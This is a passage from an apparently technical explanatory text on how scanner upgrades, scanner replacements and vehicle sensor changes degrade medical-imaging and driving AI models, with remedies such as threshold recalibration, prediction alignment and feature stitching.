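The Aberdeen centre tried a different solution when it began using Mia on current patients. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that the centre suspended all hardware and software changes to its X-ray machines during the seven-month study, because of what the earlier study had found. This can only be a temporary solution, since a hospital can't postpone upgrades for as long as it uses a model. Between February and October 2023, a newer version of Mia checked the examinations of 10,889 women. Radiologists looked again whenever Mia flagged a woman they had not called back, and they found 11 more cancers this way. Kheiron had recommended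 recalibrating Mia before the start, but the centre lacked the time and the approvals, so the study used thresholds derived from the old data. At one of the settings, Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. The researchers could not tell whether this was ordinary variation or the effect of a machine software change made before the study began.

### Correcting the scores without diagnoses

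A faster fix would use only the new machine's scores, because they are available on the day of the scan. Unsupervised prediction alignment is based on this idea, and Roschewitz and colleagues used it to restore the balance between sensitivity and specificity on unfamiliar scanners. One of them, Joe Yearsley of Kheiron, had also calculated the Aberdeen thresholds.

The method needs a set of scores from the old images and a set from the new ones. For each set, it calculates the cumulative distribution F, where F(s) is the share of cases that score s or less. It then replaces every new score s with

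s′ = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

which is the old score that held the same rank. Straight lines fill the gaps between observed scores. In the invented example with the upward shift, about 89% of women score below 2.04 on the new software, and the same share scored below 1.28 on the old. The method therefore turns 2.04 into 1.28, and the threshold can stay where it was.

Moving the threshold would produce the same flags, but a given score would still mean something different than before. That matters if a hospital also uses the scores to decide the order in which radiologists examine women. In one comparison, the average gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the observed frequency of cancer was 0.13 on the old scanner and 0.29 on a new one. After alignment, the gap on the new scanner was 0.14.

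Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on their own model rather than on Mia. To imitate a software upgrade, they sharpened images from a Hologic machine partway through a simulated stream of 250 women a week. This immediately upset the balance between sensitivity and specificity, and the method soon restored it. Each week's correction used the scores from the previous two weeks, so it was still based on old images in the first week after the upgrade and used only new ones from the third week. They also simulated a hospital that gradually switched to another manufacturer's scanner and one that added a second scanner. In both cases, the method kept the balance steady by correcting each scanner separately. It also worked on microscope images of tissue from hospitals with different staining methods.

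The method preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the AUC and can't help if an upgrade makes the model worse at telling women with cancer from healthy ones. According to the *Peer Review File*, one of the paper's anonymous referees thought this would limit the method to "very few special situations". The authors replied that their model's AUC was about 0.89 on all four makes of scanner. The same referee noted that the effects of scanner and country could be mixed up in the data. All the images from one make, IMS Giotto, came from Hungary, and the others came from the UK. The method produced its largest gain on IMS Giotto, so some of the shift it corrected there may have come from differences between the women in the two countries.

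A more serious weakness is that the method also cancels out a real rise in cancers. Suppose the scanner in the invented example doesn't change, but the hospital starts using it for women with symptoms, and the share with cancer rises from 0.8% to 10%. The share of women the model flags would rightly rise to 17.5%. Alignment would bring it back to 10.6%, in effect by raising the threshold from 1.28 to about 1.76. Sensitivity would fall from 85% to 71%, so the model would miss about 290 of every 1,000 cancers instead of 154.

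The referees asked how an automatic system would avoid this mistake, so Roschewitz and colleagues added an experiment in which the share of cancerous tissue changed but the images did not. The further the share moved from its old value, the more the method altered the scores. A large correction can serve as an alarm, but its size isn't enough to identify the cause. They recommend tracking patients' ages and other characteristics alongside the scores, and leaving a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it so that someone can investigate. If the new share of cancers is known, the hospital can resample the old set of scores to match it before aligning. The method suits screening programmes better than most clinics, because the share of women with cancer tends to stay roughly constant. Knowing the upgrade date, as in Aberdeen, would also make it easier to decide whether to correct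 the scores.

### When the score stays the same and the measurement changes

Some models also measure what they find, and new processing can alter the measurement without affecting the score. A CT scanner records how much of an X-ray beam gets through the body along many lines. Software then reconstructs cross-sections from these readings, using a filter called the reconstruction kernel. A soft kernel gives a smooth picture, while a sharp one brings out edges but also noise. Hospitals can apply both kernels to the same readings, so the patient and the X-ray exposure are identical and the comparison is cleaner than the one in Aberdeen.

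Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, used such pairs from a large US lung-screening trial to test a detector for lung nodules, small growths that are occasionally cancerous. Across 155 nodules matched between the two versions, the detector's confidence did not change detectably, but its diameter measurements changed by an average of 0.27 mm, up or down.

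That is less than the 0.41 mm that Soliman treats as normal variation between repeat scans, but it can move a nodule across a size cut-off. Doctors use guidelines from the Fleischner Society, a group of chest-imaging specialists, which base follow-up partly on whether a nodule reaches 6 or 8 mm. Changing the kernel moved eight of the 155 nodules (5.2%) into a different size category. In a larger set of 367 nodules, Soliman counted only changes greater than 0.41 mm. By that stricter test, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm changed category (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%), and none above 10 mm did.

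Neither of the repairs for Mia would help here. The detector finds the same nodules with the same confidence, so the share of patients flagged would not reveal the problem, and there is no shift in scores to correct. Subtracting a fixed amount from each diameter would not work either, because some nodules appear larger with the sharp kernel and others smaller. A hospital could avoid the problem by always giving the detector images made with the same kernel, if it knows which kernel produced each image.

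The effect also depends on what has changed in the image. In about 180 other scans, Soliman simulated a lower X-ray dose and a different kernel separately. The extra noise from the lower dose reduced the detector's confidence, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not change the measured diameters. The simulated kernel changed the diameters but did not reduce the detector's confidence. The diameters changed by about 1 mm, almost four times as much as with the real change of kernel, even though the simulated kernel altered the fine texture of the image far less. This is a reason for caution about the sharpening test of prediction alignment, because a real upgrade may change an image in ways that simple sharpening does not.

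In Aberdeen, a clue in the image headers led to the explanation, but the kernel field in CT headers can be too coarse to help. On scans of a test object, the field read "STANDARD" for two quite different methods of reconstruction. A simple classifier using four measurements of the image's noise and sharpness told them apart with an AUC of 0.995. On patients' scans, it distinguished soft from sharp kernels with an AUC of about 0.95. Soliman tested only one detector, mostly on solid nodules, so the size of these effects may differ for commercial products. But the classifier needs no diagnoses, and a hospital could run one like it on every incoming scan to detect changes in processing that the header does not record.

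## When a medical scanner is replaced

When a hospital replaces a scanner, it changes the X-ray tube and detector, which a software upgrade leaves in place. The settings and image processing also change, and sometimes the manufacturer does too. A model may then receive images from a machine that was rare or absent in its development data, as Google found when it tested its breast-screening model in the UK.

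### A threshold from 2016 on the machines of 2023

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first ran the model on old examinations of 115,973 women from five NHS services. Most of the examinations were from 2015 and 2016, and the team chose a separate decision threshold for each service. Overall, the model's recall rate was 6.5%, compared with 5.5% for the first radiologist to read each case.

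The results were similar for Hologic, GE and Siemens machines, but they differed between two generations of Hologic machine. On the older Lorad Selenia, which supplied 77,840 examinations, the recall rate was 6.3%. On the newer Selenia Dimensions, it was 10.9% (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 11.8%). The newer machine supplied only 4,692 examinations (4% of the total), so it had little effect on the overall figure.

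Between November 2023 and February 2024, the team connected the model to 12 sites belonging to two London services. The model ran silently, meaning it processed live images but its output did not affect anyone's care. Its initial thresholds came from the historical data. After about two weeks, it was still too early to know which women had cancer, so the team compared the model's recall rate with the first radiologist's and then adjusted the thresholds.

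| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First radiologist, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Model, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First radiologist, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

With the original thresholds, the model flagged about 440 of 3,678 women, while the first radiologists flagged about 175. If the model had replaced the second radiologist, most of the extra flags would have gone to a panel of arbitrators, and Kelly and colleagues estimate that one arbitration takes as much time as five ordinary readings. Adjusting the thresholds only partly solved the problem. The team wanted the model's flag rate to exceed the first radiologist's by no more than two percentage points. The model met this target at service 1, but at service 2 the gap was still 5.3 points.

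The AUC, calculated for each breast separately, was 0.98 in both the old and the live examinations, which suggests that the main problem was the threshold. But the live examinations included only 73 cancers, all detected through that round of screening, and such cancers are easier for the model to detect. In the old examinations, the model flagged 91.3% of the cancers detected at screening, but only 54.1% of all cancers found within 39 months. If the newer machines had made subtle cancers harder for the model to distinguish from healthy tissue, an AUC based on the easier cancers might not have fallen.

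### How much of the rise came from the scanners

Kelly and colleagues believe that since 2016 the services had introduced the Selenia Dimensions, the radiologists' specificity had risen, and the mix of women had changed.

The radiologists' behaviour cannot explain why the model flagged more women, because the model scores the images without using their decisions. At most, their behaviour widened the gap between the two recall rates.

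The published figures also make a change in patients an unlikely explanation. Screening found cancer in 0.79% of women in the live phase and 0.76% in the old examinations, and the median age was 59 in both periods. A larger share of women attending for the first time would not be enough either. The model had flagged 7.1% of such women in the old examinations, so the rate would have been well below 11% even if every woman had been attending for the first time.

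The change of scanners, however, could account for most of the rise. If both services had moved entirely from the Lorad Selenia to the Selenia Dimensions, the recall rate predicted from the old examinations would be about 10.9%, not far below the 11.3% and 12.3% the team observed. The Lorad Selenia was probably out of use by the live phase. It supplied two thirds of Google's old examinations, but the audit by Mackenzie and colleagues, which overlapped with the live phase, lists none among 498 UK systems.

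This evidence is still indirect. The two Hologic scanner models imaged different women, and the examinations from the newer one may come from a few sites with their own patients and thresholds. Some sites may also have been using the later 3Dimensions by 2023. But the rise fits the Aberdeen study, in which another company's AI model flagged far too many women on the Selenia Dimensions.

Kelly and colleagues write in their discussion that changes in machine type resulted in "a doubling of the recall rate", but they do not say which two rates they are comparing. The rate on one Hologic model was 1.7 times the rate on the other. The live rate before the adjustment was about 1.8 times the average in the old examinations, but that average covers five services rather than two, and the difference also reflects everything else that had changed, so 1.7 is the better estimate of the scanner's effect.

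Google's summary for general readers, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), describes a shift between historical training data and modern clinical data. But the paper traces the high recall rate to the 2016 data used to set the thresholds. Because the problem lay in the thresholds, the team could correct much of the error after two weeks without retraining the model. Kelly and colleagues expect that threshold changes can compensate for moderate drift, but that a substantial change in how a machine acquires images may require retraining.

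### One algorithm on three makes of machine

A breast screening programme in the Swiss canton of St Gallen used mammography machines from three manufacturers at the same time. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* describes a test of ProFound AI, a commercial product from iCAD, on 22,673 of the programme's examinations from 2022 and 2023. Screening detected 115 cancers in these examinations, and another 15 appeared within the following year. ProFound AI gives each examination a score of up to 100.

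The researchers looked for the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity, first for all the machines together and then for each machine.

| | Siemens Inspiration | GE Pristina | Philips L50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers detected at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| **Common threshold** | 23 | 23 | 23 |
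| Women flagged | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
| **Separate thresholds** | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Women flagged | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |

Separate thresholds reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, or about 1,340 fewer women. The number of cancers flagged rose from 109 to 111 of 130, because four cancers detected at screening were newly flagged and two were no longer flagged.

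On the Philips machines, however, the product still missed eight of the 33 cancers the radiologists had detected. The researchers concluded that a programme might have to stop using such a product on certain machines. They suspect iCAD trained it on too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that the roughly six million training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details.

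The evidence that ProFound AI ranks Philips cases less well is weaker than the missed cancers suggest. There were only 35 known cancers on those machines, so the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity of 77.1% runs from 59.9% to 89.6%. The rule for choosing thresholds also happened to select one for the Philips machines that flagged few women. A lower threshold might have caught more cancers but caused more false alarms. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on Philips, against 87.7% on Siemens and 86.8% on GE, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. All these figures may be somewhat too favourable, because there were too few cancers to set the thresholds on one set of examinations and test them on another.

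The programme also faced problems that better thresholds would not solve. One site's machine was incompatible with the software until September 2023, so the researchers had to exclude its 4,256 examinations. At the other sites, iCAD had licensed the product for all three machines, but neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first how much the scores differed. A radiologist who reads images from several machines could easily dismiss a score of 28 as low, although that was the median score for cancers detected on the Philips machines.

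### Changing manufacturer and keeping the old threshold

If one of those Swiss sites had replaced its Philips machine with a Siemens one and kept the threshold of 16, the product would have flagged more than a quarter of the women there, since it flagged 23.5% of women on Siemens machines even at a threshold of 23. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this kind of mistake on three other commercial products. Their data came from three Swedish regions, one with Philips machines and two with GE machines, and included 7,790 examinations of women with cancer.

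For each product, the researchers used one manufacturer's images to find the threshold at which the product detected cancer at the same rate as the radiologists. They then applied that threshold to the other manufacturer's images. The table shows the changes relative to a correctly chosen threshold.

| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Philips threshold on GE images** | | | |
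| Cancer detection rate | −30% | −13% | −33% |
| False positive rate | −78% | −39% | −70% |
| **GE threshold on Philips images** | | | |
| Cancer detection rate | +33% | +11% | +33% |
| False positive rate | +442% | +63% | +436% |

If a hospital replaced a Philips machine with a GE one, two of the products would find roughly a third fewer cancers than they should. Replacing a GE machine with a Philips one would multiply their false positives by more than five. The change affected the third product much less, although it received the same images.

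Schurz and colleagues also calibrated the products on groups of women whose age, breast density or examination year did not match those of the screening population. Using only women aged 40 to 49 caused the largest of these errors, raising the cancer detection rate by up to 36% and false positives by up to 232%. Calibrating on images from the wrong manufacturer's equipment changed the detection rate by a similar amount but had by far the largest effect on false positives. The researchers suggest recalibrating after any change of screening equipment.

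Because each manufacturer's images came from different regions, part of the effect may be regional. The researchers found that age, breast density and the share of women with cancer were similar across the regions. But the products also performed differently in the two regions that used GE machines, perhaps because of different models and software versions. The radiologists used as the standard for the thresholds may also have differed between regions.

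The Swedish figures imply that all three products gave higher scores to Philips images than to GE images, while ProFound AI gave Philips images much lower scores in Switzerland. The three products also had a significantly higher AUC on Philips images than on GE images. Philips images are therefore unlikely to be hard for every AI system to use, although the Swedish and Swiss machines may have been different Philips models. A gap in ProFound AI's training data is a more plausible explanation for its low Swiss scores. These results also mean that a hospital can't rely on a correction worked out for another product.

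### When the ranking suffers too

A new threshold is not enough if the replacement scanner affects some cases more than others. For example, a slightly blurrier detector might hide the specks of calcium that reveal some cancers, while larger tumours remain just as visible. Scores would then fall for only some of the women with cancer.

In the invented programme of 10,000 women, healthy women had an average score of 0 and the 80 women with cancer had an average of 2.3. Suppose a new scanner lowers the second average to 1.5 and leaves the healthy women's scores alone. If the scores are still normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then

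AUC = Φ(gap between the averages / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC falls from about 0.95 to 0.86. At the old threshold, the model now misses 33 cancers instead of 12. Lowering the threshold would recover some of them, but only by flagging more healthy women than before.

The problem would lower the recall rate only from 10.6% to 10.4%, because nearly all the women a screening model flags are healthy. The check that Google's team made after two weeks was well suited to finding a misplaced threshold, but it could not have detected this kind of damage. A hospital needs confirmed cancers from the new machine to detect it. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity in a subgroup of women to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers detected at screening, and the same arithmetic applies to a scanner. They equate this with 10,000 to 15,000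 examinations, but at the rate at which they detected cancers in their own live phase, it would take 19,000 to 25,000.

In a 2024 experiment by Guo and colleagues, a change of manufacturer reduced the AUC most for MRI and least for CT. The experiment is an early attempt to find out which kinds of scanner are most likely to upset the ranking. The researchers suggest that the size of the drop depends on how many settings alter an image's appearance. An MRI operator can change the timing of the radio pulses and the angle by which they tip the body's magnetisation, and each choice changes the contrast between tissues. CT settings such as slice thickness vary less between hospitals.

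The order of MRI, X-ray and CT is less certain than the explanation. Without the prostate network whose AUC fell almost to chance, the average loss for MRI would be about half that for X-ray. The paper is also inconsistent about this network. Its main results show the collapse in a network trained on Siemens scans, but its appendix describes Siemens-trained networks as transferring well and those trained on other makes as doing so poorly. The X-ray average comes from two comparisons in one collection of Brazilian chest images, with losses of 0.018 and 0.116. CT was the most consistent, with no loss greater than 0.056 in seven comparisons.

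Guo and colleagues also tried two remedies on three of their seven datasets. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training images with images from the other manufacturers' scanners, which noticeably helped one of the prostate networks but made little difference for CT. Adding random noise to the training images never helped and made performance worse on both kinds of scanner. Noise is only one of the ways real scanners differ, so adding it did not imitate a new scanner well.

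These networks learned from one group of scanners at a time, whereas commercial products usually learn from several, so the later mammography studies are a better guide to what a hospital can expect. In Google's study, a newer machine from the same manufacturer mainly made the threshold unsuitable. The Swedish products ranked cases less well on one make of machine than on the other, so a hospital that changes manufacturer should check the ranking even after it has corrected the threshold.

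### Separating the scanner from the diagnosis

If a replacement does damage the ranking, the model needs retraining, which in most designs requires images from the new scanner with known diagnoses. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed to avoid most of this work. The system interprets optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with reflected infrared light.

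The system has two stages. A segmentation network turns the scan into a map that labels each point as one of 15 classes, such as a layer of the retina, a pocket of fluid or an image artefact. A classification network then uses only this map to suggest a diagnosis and decide how urgently the patient needs a specialist. Because the scanner's noise and contrast do not reach the classification network directly, only the segmentation network needs retraining for a new scanner, so that it learns how each tissue looks in the new images.

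This greatly reduces the need for new diagnoses. The classification network was trained on 14,884 scans with clinical labels, but the segmentation network was trained on only 877 scans, with about three of the 128 slices in each outlined by hand. An expert can outline tissue on the day of the scan, without waiting for the patient's outcome.

On scans of 997 patients from the original type of machine, made by Topcon, the system made the wrong referral decision in 5.5% of cases. A single network that went straight from scan to decision had the same error rate, so the extra stage did not reduce accuracy. De Fauw and colleagues then tested the system on 116 patients scanned with Heidelberg Engineering's Spectralis machine, which they chose partly because its images look very different. They report that referral accuracy did not fall when the tissue maps were made from the new machine's scans.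 An error rate of 5.5% would mean only about six mistakes in 116 patients, so the test could have missed a modest decline. The design also depends on describing a disease by the shape and position of tissues, which is easier in the retina's layers than in a mammogram, where a cancer may be a faint distortion.

In pathology, researchers are trying to remove the scanner's influence inside the model instead. Laboratories scan stained slices of tissue, and pathology foundation models turn the scans into lists of numbers, which other software uses to make diagnoses. A laboratory can scan the same slide on several machines, so researchers can compare scanners without differences between patients affecting the results. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive (2025)*, from the company Lunit, warns that a model's output for the same tissue may change with the scanner.

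Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, used slides from five scanners to learn how a change of machine alters these numbers. Their method uses other parts of a slide to predict the shift in the part of interest, then corrects for it without retraining the foundation model. On average, this brought the numbers from two scanners only 16% to 39% closer together. It worked better with other parts of the same slide than with unrelated tissue from the same scanner. This suggests that a scanner's effect depends partly on the slide, in which case a fixed correction for each scanner would leave some of the shift in place. Such uneven shifts can also change the ranking of cases. But Hou and Huang measured the distance between lists of numbers, which doesn't show how many diagnoses would change.

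Tests on medical tasks provide more direct evidence. The Lunit researchers added a penalty for scanner differences while training a model to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene from slides of lung cancer. The model then worked notably better across scanners and predicted the mutation at least as well as before. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance (2026)* describes a more general version, which makes a small update to the foundation model itself using publicly available images of matched tissue. The update made the models less sensitive to scanners and staining methods and improved their performance on most of the later tasks.

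## When a vehicle's sensors are replaced, moved or removed

A driving system has to locate every pedestrian and car in three dimensions. It does this partly from sizes, positions and point patterns that are specific to the sensors used to collect its development data, so a new lens or a higher mounting can cause errors even if the new recordings are as clear as the old ones.

### How a new lens shifts distances

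In a pinhole camera, the simplest mathematical model of a camera, an object's height in the image is

size in pixels = focal length × object height / distance

where the focal length is also in pixels. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 30 metres away is 85 pixels tall. A replacement camera with a focal length 20% longer makes her 102 pixels tall. A detector that learned distances from the old camera would place her at 1,500 × 1.7 / 102 = 25 metres.

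The estimate is always five sixths of the true distance, so the error grows from 2 metres for an object at 12 metres to 10 metres for one at 60. The usual scoring rule for the nuScenes driving dataset accepts position errors of up to 4 metres, so every object beyond 24 metres would count as missed even though the detector had found it. A shorter focal length is more dangerous because it makes objects seem farther away than they are. If it is 20% shorter, the pedestrian at 30 metres seems to be at 37.5, and a car travelling at 54 km/h covers those extra 7.5 metres in half a second.

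A detector can also judge distance from how far below the horizon a pedestrian's feet appear. A longer focal length increases both this gap and the pedestrian's size in the image by the same 20%, so both cues give the same wrong distance. Raising the camera moves the feet down in the image but leaves the pedestrian's size unchanged, so the two cues give different distances.

A small tilt can do more harm than either change. From a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, the feet of a pedestrian 30 metres away are 2.9 degrees below the horizon. If a new bracket tilts the camera down by one degree and the software still treats it as level, the feet appear to be 1.9 degrees below the horizon, and the software calculates a distance of 46 metres. With a one-degree upward tilt, it calculates 22 metres.

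Software can correct all of these errors if it has the camera's new focal length, height and angle. For example, shrinking the new image by a sixth makes the pedestrian 85 pixels tall again. But a longer lens narrows the view, and software cannot recover a child who is now outside it. Real detectors often perform poorly after such changes. Those in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* lost an average of 19.6% mAP when moved from one vehicle's camera set-up to another's.

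### How a new lidar changes the number of points

A lidar measures distance directly, so replacing it does not move a pedestrian from 30 metres to 25. It changes how many points she returns. A lidar sends out pulses at fixed angles, so the number that hit an object is roughly

(height / (distance × vertical spacing)) × (width / (distance × horizontal spacing))

with the spacings in radians. *LightLoc++* (2026), a paper on using lidar to work out a vehicle's position, gives the specifications of three lidars that its researchers mounted on one car. The table applies the formula to a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide, assuming that the beams are evenly spaced and every pulse that hits her returns.

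| Lidar | Vertical spacing | Horizontal spacing | Points at 30 m | Points at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouster OS1-128 (128 beams) | 0.35° | 0.18° | 50 | 12 |
| Ouster OS1-64 (64 beams) | 0.71° | 0.35° | 12 | 3 |
| Hesai XT-32 (32 beams) | 1.0° | 0.20° | 16 | 4 |

After a change from the 128-beam lidar to the 64-beam one, a pedestrian at 30 metres returns as few points as a pedestrian at 60 metres did before. The 32-beam lidar gets slightly more points from the pedestrian than the 64-beam one because each of its beams takes 1,800 measurements per turn instead of 1,024. However, those points form about three rows of five instead of four or five rows of three. The number of beams alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector will work with a new lidar.

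### Training on one lidar and testing on another

Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, trained a network to label every lidar point with a class such as car, person or vegetation. They used three public datasets: KITTI (one 64-beam lidar), nuScenes (one 32-beam lidar, with five successive scans combined) and Waymo (several of the company's own lidars). Their score, mIoU, is the number of points that both the network and the annotators assigned to a class, divided by the number that at least one of them did, averaged over all classes. The table gives the scores of their standard network in per cent.

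| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 61.1 | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| nuScenes | 48.7 | 69.7 | 45.0 |
| Waymo | 49.2 | 43.4 | 74.7 |
| Both datasets other than the test one | 52.0 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| All three | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.9 |

On nuScenes, the network trained on Waymo data scored 26 points lower than the one trained on nuScenes. Training on two datasets other than the test dataset was better than training on one, but still left a gap of 9 to 24 points. Training on all three closed most of the gap, though the network still scored four to six points lower on nuScenes and Waymo than a network trained on that dataset alone.

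Rist and colleagues also tried to make the network less dependent on the scan pattern without using data from the new lidar. During training, the network still received a single scan, but it also had to label points from neighbouring scans and recognise the empty space between the lidar and the surfaces its beams hit. This raised the score from 43.4 to 50.2 when they moved from Waymo to nuScenes, and from 45.0 to 52.5 in the other direction. When they moved to or from KITTI, the same method slightly reduced the scores.

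They suspect that differences between the locations explain this better than differences between the lidars. The nuScenes and Waymo recordings come mostly from dense cities, while KITTI includes motorways and less populated areas. If so, the large losses in the table are also partly due to location, and they overstate the loss that changing the lidar would cause on the same streets.

*Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, from the company TIER IV, is a better guide because both of its vehicles drove in urban and suburban Japan and the annotators followed the same rules for both. The "robotaxi" had a 128-beam lidar on the roof and several 16-beam ones around it. The "robobus" had 40-beam and 64-beam lidars spread around its body. A detector trained on the taxi's data scored 53.1 mAP on the bus's recordings, compared with 62.0 for one trained on the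 bus's own data.

Most of that loss came from larger vehicles. The taxi-trained detector scored 36.4 for buses, while a detector trained on both datasets scored 86.6. For pedestrians, the taxi-trained detector scored 65.0, slightly better than the other. The lidar layout is probably not the only reason for the poor bus score. Even on the taxi's own recordings, the taxi-trained detector scored 49.7 for buses, and adding the robobus data to its training raised this to 66.4. The taxi data may have contained too few buses, or too little variety among them.

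A small amount of labelled data recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Further training on 10% of the robobus data raised the taxi-trained detector's score to 61.8, and using all of it gave 64.6. Unlabelled data did not help. When the labels came from a larger model instead of people, the overall score fell to 52.0 and the pedestrian score from 65.0 to 58.6. The researchers suspect that the larger model labelled small objects inaccurately.

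Training on data from a variety of lidars can also help with a lidar that isn't in that data. *LightLoc++* trained the main part of a positioning network on various datasets, then trained only the final layers for each new place. On recordings from a 128-beam Velodyne lidar, the average position error was 2.12 metres when the main part was trained on nuScenes and 0.98 metres when it was trained on the paper's own three-lidar dataset. Neither dataset contained the Velodyne lidar, but they also differ in their streets and size, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the variety of lidars. Penalising the network for describing the same place differently depending on the lidar reduced the error further, to 0.87 metres.

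### Moving the sensors or changing the vehicle

Moving a lidar changes the coordinates of everything it records. If the lidar is 1.8 metres above the road, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall occupies heights from −1.8 to −0.1 metres relative to it. Raising the lidar to 2.3 metres moves the pedestrian to between −2.3 and −0.6 metres, a range the detector may have learned to associate only with road and kerbs.

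*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 competition with a sensor-placement track. Teams trained detectors on simulated recordings from some lidar placements, and the organisers tested them on placements that were not in the training data. The organisers' own detector scored 0.605 mAP and the best entry scored 0.784. Point Loom, the team that came second, reported that the organisers' detector scored 87.9 on fixed placements and 63.0 on varied ones, a loss of about 25 points. Point Loom's own system scored 90.4 and 74.6, a loss of about 16 points.

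The winning team used GBlobs, a method that replaces the absolute coordinates of points with a description of the shape of each small neighbourhood. Raising the lidar changes the coordinates of the points on a pedestrian's shoulder but hardly changes the shape they form. Beyond 30 metres, where points are sparse, the team switched to an ordinary detector. Point Loom had a better combined score than the winner and estimated the speed of objects more accurately, with an average error of 0.6 metres per second compared with the winner's 2.6.

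The improvement from 0.605 to 0.784 is also an unreliable measure of how well the teams solved the placement problem. The third-placed team, Smartqiu, reported that combining several successive scans raised its score from 0.605 to 0.729, and that adding a mixture of placements to the training data then raised it only to 0.743. Combining scans gives the detector more points on every object, which would probably help with a fixed placement too.

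A harder track asked teams to transfer a detector from cars to drones and then to four-legged robots, whose lidars are at unfamiliar heights and angles, with labels only for the car recordings. The best entry scored 58.54 on the four-legged robots. One step, which estimated the ground plane in each scan and rotated the scan to level it, added 5.09 points. The size of the improvement over the organisers' detector is unclear, because Kong and colleagues give that detector's score as 45.07 in their table, but the separate car and pedestrian scores in their text average about 35. They also don't report how well the detectors worked on cars, so the loss caused by the change of platform is unknown.

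Developers can rarely run such tests on existing data. Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic (2026) point out in *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* that many datasets come from one type of vehicle, so the height and angle of each sensor never vary. They used a simulator to compare views from a vehicle with views from the roadside. A camera detector trained on the vehicle's view scored 0.51 for cars from that view and zero from the roadside, while lidar detectors did not get worse. Hallyburton and colleagues call these results illustrative, and many of the scores are exactly 0 or 1, which suggests a small or easy test. RoboSense is stronger evidence, and its lidar detectors did get worse when the sensor placement changed.

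### When the perception model improves and the driving gets worse

Restoring the detector's accuracy may not be enough. In an end-to-end driving system, a perception network compresses the sensor recordings into a set of numbers, and a second network, the driving policy, turns those numbers into steering and braking. Engineers who change the sensors will usually retrain the perception network. The retrained network may describe the road just as well, but it will encode that information in different numbers, which the policy may misinterpret because it was trained on the old ones.

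Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, measured this effect in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their score is the share of a route that the car completes, minus penalties for collisions, traffic violations and leaving the lane. With its original perception network, the car scored 98.58. When they replaced that network with an otherwise identical one whose training had started from different random numbers, the score fell to 34.91. When they also changed the number and position of the cameras, it fell to 15.31.

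The poor result came from pairing the new perception network with the old network's output layers, which gave an mIoU of only 0.186 for mapping the road. With the output layers it was trained with, the new network reached 0.601, slightly better than the old network's 0.593.

Li and colleagues' remedy was a small "stitching" layer T that translates the new numbers into the old ones while the policy stays fixed:

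action = policy(T(new perception network(new recording)))

The simplest version multiplies the new network's outputs by a matrix and adds a constant. Li and colleagues chose the matrix and constant that minimised the squared difference between the translated outputs and the old network's outputs, using 2,048 pairs of outputs for the same scenes. This worked well when the networks differed only in their random starting numbers, but after the change of cameras it restored the score only to 43.79. A small convolutional layer, trained to make the old output layers map the road correctly again, did much better.

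| After the change of cameras | Driving score | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 15.31 | none |
| Matrix | 43.79 | 0.02 hours |
| Convolutional layer | 91.19 | 0.91 hours |
| Retraining the policy | 97.56 | 22.18 hours |

The convolutional layer needed no new practice driving, while retraining took 70,000 steps in the simulator. But the layer needed labelled recordings from the new cameras, and the repaired car still drove worse than the retrained one. The test covered only one scenario, a right turn without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic, so it can't show whether the repair would work in rarer situations. A company that used such a layer would still have to test the whole car again, because a separate test of the perception network would not have detected any loss of perception quality behind the drop from 98.58 to 34.91.

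### Sensor changes on real vehicles

When Uber moved its self-driving test cars from the Ford Fusion to the Volvo XC90, it cut the number of lidars from seven to one and cameras from 20 to seven, and increased the number of radars from seven to ten, Reuters reported in March 2018. Former employees told Reuters that the change had created a blind zone around the car, which the lidar's manufacturer, Velodyne, said was about three metres.

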